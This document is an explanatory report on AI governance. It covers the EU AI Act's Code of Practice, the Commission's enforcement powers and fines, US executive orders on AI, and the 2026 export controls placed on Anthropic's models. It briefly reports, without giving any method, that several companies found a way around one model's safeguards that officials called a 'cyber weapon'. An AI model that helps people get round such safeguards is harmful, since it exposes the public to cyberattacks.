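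For serious incidents, the Code turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into a number of days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "not later than two days" |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | "not later than five days" |
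| A death | "not later than 10 days" |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "not later than 15 days" |

In all four categories, a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the incident is enough to require a report. The company then reports "at least every four weeks" until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report "not later than 60 days" afterwards. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

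The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission argues in its guidelines that the reporting duty still covers serious breaches, because providers have separate duties to reduce risk and protect the model. If the EU's courts accept that reading, providers that have not signed the Code must report such breaches too.

### Who has signed and who has not

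Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google shared some of these concerns but signed. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, hoped that the Code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools. He also warned that departures from copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

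Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

### Three hard cases

A provider that doesn't sign the Code commits no offence, but it must still meet every duty in the Act. Article 55 requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", as myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* quotes it, and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. The Code will probably influence that assessment. For example, if a provider takes three weeks to report that its model disabled a power grid, it can say that it never accepted the Code's two-day deadline. But the Commission can point out that most of its competitors did, and ask why three weeks was not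 undue delay.

A signatory might also break the Code without clearly breaking the Act. Suppose it reports a theft of model weights on the ninth day instead of the fifth, because its engineers were still establishing what the thieves had taken. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists the grounds for a fine, which include infringing the Act and supplying misleading information, but not breaching a code of practice. The Commission would have to show that nine days was too long under the Act itself. The company might well win that argument. However, it could no longer cite its adherence to the Code as evidence, and it could expect closer supervision.

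The Code is harder to enforce if the company lets staff use an unreleased model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. This breaks the Code's rule on when a company may proceed, but the company could still argue that the Act excludes research before release. The Commission could fine it only if that argument failed.

The European Commission says a signatory may withdraw "at any time". A company could do so a week before a release that its own framework rules out. Withdrawing would end its commitment not to proceed, but not its duty under the Act to mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office would also still have the framework, in which the company had explained why it considered such a risk unacceptable, and the company would have to explain why the same risk was now tolerable. Withdrawal is therefore easy, but it could create more problems for a company about to take a large risk than for one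 that objected to paperwork and had good safeguards of its own.

### Too much or too little

Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis. Article 55 does not mention risk committees, deadlines in days or a right for outside evaluators to publish. The law firm Latham & Watkins also warns that the Code's detailed compliance and audit provisions may conflict with companies' existing processes. The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet duties they already have.

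Signing the Code is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses may still have to compare its measures with the Code's and justify the differences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Much of the chapter is a reasonable reading of broad words in Article 55, such as "mitigate" and "adequate". The chapter's rules on how a company organises its management have less basis in that article, and a company with a different structure could reasonably defend its own.

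The burden also depends on how many companies the rules cover. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, and asked the Commission to narrow its scope.

Other critics object that the Code lets companies set their own risk thresholds. Two developers could test equally dangerous models, set different thresholds and both release them. A company under pressure from a rival could also revise its risk tiers upwards, as long as it recorded and explained the change. The chapter defines "best practice" partly as what providers of such models accept, so that benchmark would weaken if they all became less careful.

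The drafters defend their approach by saying they faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a fixed limit in the Code would have strengthened Meta's argument that the Code went too far. Scientists also don't agree on how to measure many of these risks, and a number fixed in 2025 might already be out of date. The Code instead requires companies to write down their thresholds, justify them and show them to the AI Office, which can challenge a weak justification.

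This is an improvement on a private threshold, but it works only if the AI Office has people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The same experts wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The Commission has since promised a review at least every two years, but it will only invite signatories to sign an updated version, so a company could decline any stricter thresholds.

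## How the European Commission can enforce the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine its provider. It can use these powers only against providers of general-purpose models. Enforcement for most other AI products depends on national authorities, many of which are not ready.

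### The AI Office and the national authorities

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activemind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority that needs help with a model can ask the Commission to use these powers.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this central enforcement with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which relies on national authorities that must cooperate in cross-border cases. Frontier developers sell the same model in every member state, so a single regulator makes sense. It also prevents developers from getting a more lenient supervisor by choosing where to put their European headquarters.

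National authorities oversee most AI systems. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority to check systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Each state must also have a notifying authority, which designates the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

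The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It would supervise a model developer's own chatbot, while the Spanish authority would supervise a recruitment tool that a company in Madrid built on the same model.

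The Commission can also regulate some AI products under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the DSA the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections and minors. But the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models. Böswald recommends that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

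### How ready the member states are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the two kinds of authority the Act requires. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had appointed both and twelve that had made partial progress, including France and Germany, whose legislation was still pending. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

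Even a state that has passed a law may not have a working regulator. Denmark, one of the nine, named the Agency for Digital Government as its regulator in a 2025 law. But in August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The two accounts conflict, perhaps because the agency had been named but was not yet able to do the job.

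The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that has not appointed a national authority to enforce the Act. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives late states more time to appoint one before those rules apply. But the original prohibitions already apply, so in some countries a person who suspects a banned system may have no national authority to complain to.

### The Commission's powers in order

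The AI Office normally begins informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and says it may use formal powers where these are not sufficient. Most of those powers have conditions attached:

| Power | Article | When the Commission may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information | 91 | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work |
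| Hold a structured dialogue | 91, 92, 93 | Optional before a request for information, access or measures |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | The information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| Require risk mitigation | 93 | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
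| Fine the provider | 101 | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to cooperate |

The AI Office can ask a provider for test records and any other information it needs to assess compliance, for example if it doubts the provider's claim that a new model cannot break into hospital networks. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

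The news site Forkast reported that the AI Office sent such requests to more than 30 providers at the end of August 2026. They included questions about safety, security, copyright and transparency. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

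The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, access or measures. In the hospital case, it could ask how the company tested the model and what safeguards it had added. During a dialogue held before a request for measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk, for example by screening users who ask for help with network security. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter, but it can reopen proceedings if the company breaks the commitment.

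If the documents don't settle the question, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act requires the Office to consult the AI Board first, which has one representative from each member state. The Office may then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows that access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would show it what the testers were doing. The provider must also ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation, so access too slow for thorough testing would not be enough.

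The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it checks their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can also appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

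If tests show that a model can break into hospital networks, the Commission can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider mitigate the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are in effect orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

The conditions for these orders differ in an odd way. The Commission does not need to evaluate a model before ordering its provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives. That power does not extend to Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. The Commission must evaluate a model before ordering mitigation, although it could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55. The Act sets no such condition for withdrawal, but the Commission would probably struggle to justify withdrawing a widely used model that it had never tested.

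### Acting before the investigation is over

Because a model could go on causing harm during a year-long investigation, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on placing a model on the market. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider has probably broken the Act, together with an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

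A provider might go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such measures, and the Commission wrote the implementing regulation itself under a mandate to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The provider could argue that a power to block a product needs a clearer basis in the Act. The Commission could answer that it can hardly protect the public from urgent risks without this power.

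### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a formula:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual worldwide turnover) and €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
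| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3 percent of that is €15 million. For smaller companies, the €15 million ceiling is a larger share of turnover, such as 5 percent at €300 million and 150 percent at €10 million.

These are maximum amounts, and the Commission may set a much lower fine or none at all. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that answered one request a week late would probably be fined far less than the €600 million maximum.

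For a large company, the maximum fine is about eleven days' turnover, which may be less than it would gain by releasing a model ahead of its rivals. The maximum is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a growing company's size. If turnover has since doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion, the maximum fine of €600 million is 1.5 percent of current turnover. For such a company, losing access to the EU market could be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

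The Commission may not be able to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines.

### The provider's defence and the courts

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can ask for the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the case file unredacted if they agree not to share it with the provider. They cannot see the Commission's internal documents.

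The provider can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, meaning it can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The EU's courts can normally annul other Commission decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but cannot replace them with their own.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission has no fixed deadline for finishing an investigation, so a case could last longer than the commercial life of the model it concerns.

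### Staff and expertise

In July 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

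In August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Those 71 people amount to roughly two officials for each provider that received a request for information that month, and they also have other work.

Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are much higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The office's budget is also modest. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million, compared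 with the £100 million the UK's AISI had started with. It also reported that AISI had recruited at least two of the office's staff.

Headcount is an imperfect measure of capacity, since the office can hire outside experts and does not need to repeat every test a developer has run. But its own staff have to judge whether a company's explanation is credible and defend that judgement in court. A small team could probably handle one or two major cases well, but would struggle if several large providers contested its findings at once.

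### Evidence and models beyond the EU's reach

The most important companies keep their engineers, internal messages and unreleased models mainly in the United States or China. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand information and access, but they do not mention searching offices or questioning staff. The Commission therefore depends heavily on companies to hand over evidence against themselves, and it can fine them for misleading answers only if it finds out that the answers were misleading.

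The Next Web reported in July that, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access, even if the model later turns out to be safe.

Models with downloadable weights are harder to control. The Commission could order a provider to stop offering such a model in the EU and to recall it, but it could not delete the copies already on other people's computers. It may also have difficulty collecting fines from a developer with no assets in Europe.

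The Commission also cannot yet enforce the Act against providers of models released before August 2025, because they have until August 2027 to comply for those models. This delay matters less for the most capable models, which developers replace quickly, than for older models that companies have built into their products.

### Political and trade pressure

The Commission both regulates AI models and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Most of the large providers it supervises are foreign, so a heavy fine could become part of a wider trade dispute. Ordering a popular model off the market would also disrupt the European businesses that use it. Uuk reports that the *New York Times* found in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

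The Commission also faces pressure to enforce the Act more firmly. Voss, an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In July, members of Parliament, think tanks and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office in an open letter to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite US resistance to international regulation.

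None of this shows that the Commission has dropped a case for political reasons. But because its powers are exclusive, no national authority can take over if it does. The GDPR, by contrast, has regulators in every member state.

### What outsiders can trigger

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can file a complaint under Article 89(2). In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to identify themselves, give reasons and include evidence where possible. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them.

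A software company that builds a legal research tool on a model can use this channel, but a law firm that only subscribes to the tool cannot. The firm, like anyone else with grounds to think the tool breaks the Act, can complain about it to a market surveillance authority. A separate complaint form exists for tools that the AI Office supervises because the same company made both the tool and the model. Neither route is designed for complaints that a developer assessed a model's systemic risks badly.

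Two other groups can alert the AI Office to problems at a model's provider. The scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" about systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. People who work with a provider can report violations anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and they may be the best source of evidence that the company would rather not hand over. Under the articles on evaluations, measures and fines, the Commission "may" act, so even a well-documented alert does not oblige it to use those powers.

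## US executive orders: whom they bind and how long they last

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act, so most federal policy on AI safety has come from presidents, largely through executive orders. These are directives to federal officials, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, and they apply to companies only through powers the president already has.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Orders about the government's own staff and purchases rarely exceed the president's powers, but an order aimed at private companies usually has to rely on a power that Congress granted for some other purpose.

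Executive orders usually include a clause that bars outsiders from suing to enforce them, so a citizen cannot go to court if an agency misses a deadline. Outsiders can still sue if an agency breaks a statute or the Constitution while carrying out an order.

A new president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but undoing what agencies have done under it takes longer. A regulation normally stays in force until the agency repeals it through public notice and comment.

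### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, and one provision also applied to the developers of the largest models.

That provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that helps the government get what it needs from industry for national defence. The Act allows the president to make companies fill defence orders before others, and to collect information from industry. Biden used the second power. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping with biological weapons or by evading human control. The companies had to report:

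- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of adversarial tests.

Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 83 trillion tokens. No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

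Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Real training runs take longer because chips never work at their full theoretical speed.

Executive Order 14110 created a duty for the Secretary of Commerce, and a company did not have to report until Commerce demanded information from it under the Defense Production Act. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had started making these demands, and in September Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies only had to supply information, so a developer could have reported alarming test results and still released the model.

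Critics objected that Congress had written the Act for defence supplies, not commercial chatbots. Defenders could point to the Act's broad wording on information and to a long history of government surveys of industry. No court resolved the dispute before the order ended.

The rest of Order 14110 mostly bound agencies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidance on testing, and large agencies had to appoint chief AI officers.

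### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. He did so through Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Commerce never finalised the reporting regulation, so little of the duty that mattered most for frontier developers remained after the change of government. If Commerce had finalised it before then, the new administration would have needed another rulemaking to remove it. The Defense Production Act itself did not change, though most of its powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

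Some of the agencies' work outlasted the order. NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI stayed in place because it was voluntary and had never depended on the order for legal force. Agencies kept their chief AI officers because the White House budget office wrote the role into new guidance in April 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up soon after the order, became CAISI. The new administration could have ended any of these but kept them in some form.

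### The orders since January 2025

| Date | Instrument | What agencies must do | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | Review and undo policies made under Order 14110; write an action plan | Nothing |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nothing by its own force, as it makes recommendations | Nothing |
| July 2025 | Order 14319, on language models the government buys | Put "unbiased AI" terms into contracts | Meet those terms if they sell to the government |
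| December 2025 | Order 14365, on state AI laws | Challenge state laws in court and identify burdensome ones | Nothing new, and state laws still apply |
| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409, on frontier models and cybersecurity | Strengthen cyber defences; test models' cyber abilities; design a voluntary access scheme | Nothing, though they may offer access |
| 29 September 2026 | Order 14434, on terminology | Write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing |

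Revoking Order 14110 left in place the policies and regulations that agencies had adopted under it. Order 14179 directed officials to review these and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. It also commissioned the Action Plan. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". The plan also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. An agency needs some other legal power to act on any of these recommendations.

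The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was aimed at state governments. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president cannot cancel a state's statute by executive order. Congress has to pass a law that displaces it, or an agency has to issue a valid rule under power that Congress has given it. Trump therefore ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Secretary of Commerce to list the state laws that the Secretary considered onerous. He told other agencies to consider federal standards that might displace state rules, and whether to withhold some grants from states on the list.

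A developer covered by a state AI law has to obey it until a court blocks it or a legislature changes it, even if the president opposes it. States can also contest the threat to their grants, because the executive generally needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to federal money.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the national legislative framework that the administration proposed in March 2026. The framework is a request for Congress to act and binds nobody in the meantime.

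### Thirty days of voluntary access

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main order of 2026 on frontier models. It clearly distinguishes what agencies must do from what companies may choose to do. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the government's cyber defences and form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

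Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

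The scheme does not cover developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also warns that officials could define covered models too narrowly, or find a month too short to identify the risks. The order came with no new funding. Its test covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. Order 14110's definition of a dangerous model had included both abilities.

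Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. This reassured companies but gave them limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can claim under that section, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence for two models under export control law. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported this as a reversal of the order. The demand certainly reversed policy, but it probably did not breach the order. Even if it had, section 5(c) would have stopped the developer from suing on that ground.

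### A new name and a task force

Order 14434 directs agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the order applies it to everything that federal law already defines as AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

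Agencies have been slow to comply even with this. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on 6 December that some of them still wrote "AI".

On the day he signed that order, Trump also signed the voluntary Accord with AI companies and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others.

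Trump did not say what powers the task force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Without a statute, it can use only the powers its members already hold in their posts, and a Director of National Intelligence has no general authority to inspect or fine an AI developer. In December the task force agreed with the Accord's signatories on dates for hiring outside auditors, but Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that these pledges remain voluntary.

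### Contracts, export controls and emergencies

A president can put pressure on companies through powers that have little to do with AI safety. The mildest of these is procurement. Under the July 2025 order on language models, agencies must require the models they buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. This will presumably become a condition of sale for developers.

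Most large developers want the government's business. The White House reports that in May 2026 the Department of War (the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. The department can also exclude a supplier. In February it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls that attempt to exclude the company "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

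Export controls apply even to companies that never sell to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a regulation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

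The broadest power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the government block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Order 14110 relied on it to require Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training large models. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when the order ended.

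### Stopping a release tomorrow

If a company were about to release a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software, an executive order forbidding the release would face the same objection as Truman's seizure of the steel mills, because no statute clearly gives the president that power. The Defense Production Act helps the government obtain information and supplies, but using it to keep a product off the market would require a bold reading of the law. Order 14409 depends on the developer's consent.

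The president could ask developers to cooperate without ordering them to. In June 2026, one developer agreed to release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

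Anthropic had refused a similar request earlier that month. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official saying that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause its latest models. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

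The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a way around Fable's safeguards made a "cyber weapon" operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

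Commerce cited as legal grounds a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule on items that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but knows of no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to every foreign person.

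It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

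Commerce could argue that access to a model leaks its technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of slow reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

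Rozenshtein raised a narrower theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's dangerous answers. Working attack code, for example, might be information necessary to develop hacking tools that are already subject to export rules. This theory is more convincing, but it supports a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on the whole model, because most of the model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would mainly affect foreign staff who handle them, perhaps including people needed to repair the safeguards.

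The courts never had to choose between these theories. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. On 26 June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, and the following week it lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, it did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The plaintiff then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by the plaintiff's law firm, Spencer Fane.

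To avoid the argument over exports, a president could turn to emergency powers, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency statute exempts "informational materials", an exception Congress added to protect the exchange of ideas, and a developer could plausibly argue that it covers a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that emergency powers are an even weaker legal basis than export controls. It also notes that an existing emergency declaration on information technology was designed to keep foreign products out of the United States.

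A president can probably stop a release at short notice, at least for a few weeks, because a company that ignores the letter risks heavy penalties long before a court decides whether the letter was lawful. The 2018 Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, which makes them harder to challenge. The method would work less well against a developer that could verify its customers' nationality, because that developer could still sell to US citizens and permanent residents. It would fail if the developer had already published the weights, since export rules generally do not cover published software.

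The power has few safeguards against favouritism when used this way. The letter to Anthropic was secret and set no standard that other developers could follow, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to send more private letters like this one. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar system that would let the government block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

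## US statutes that can make safety promises enforceable

Congress has not written the kind of framework Amodei asked for, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

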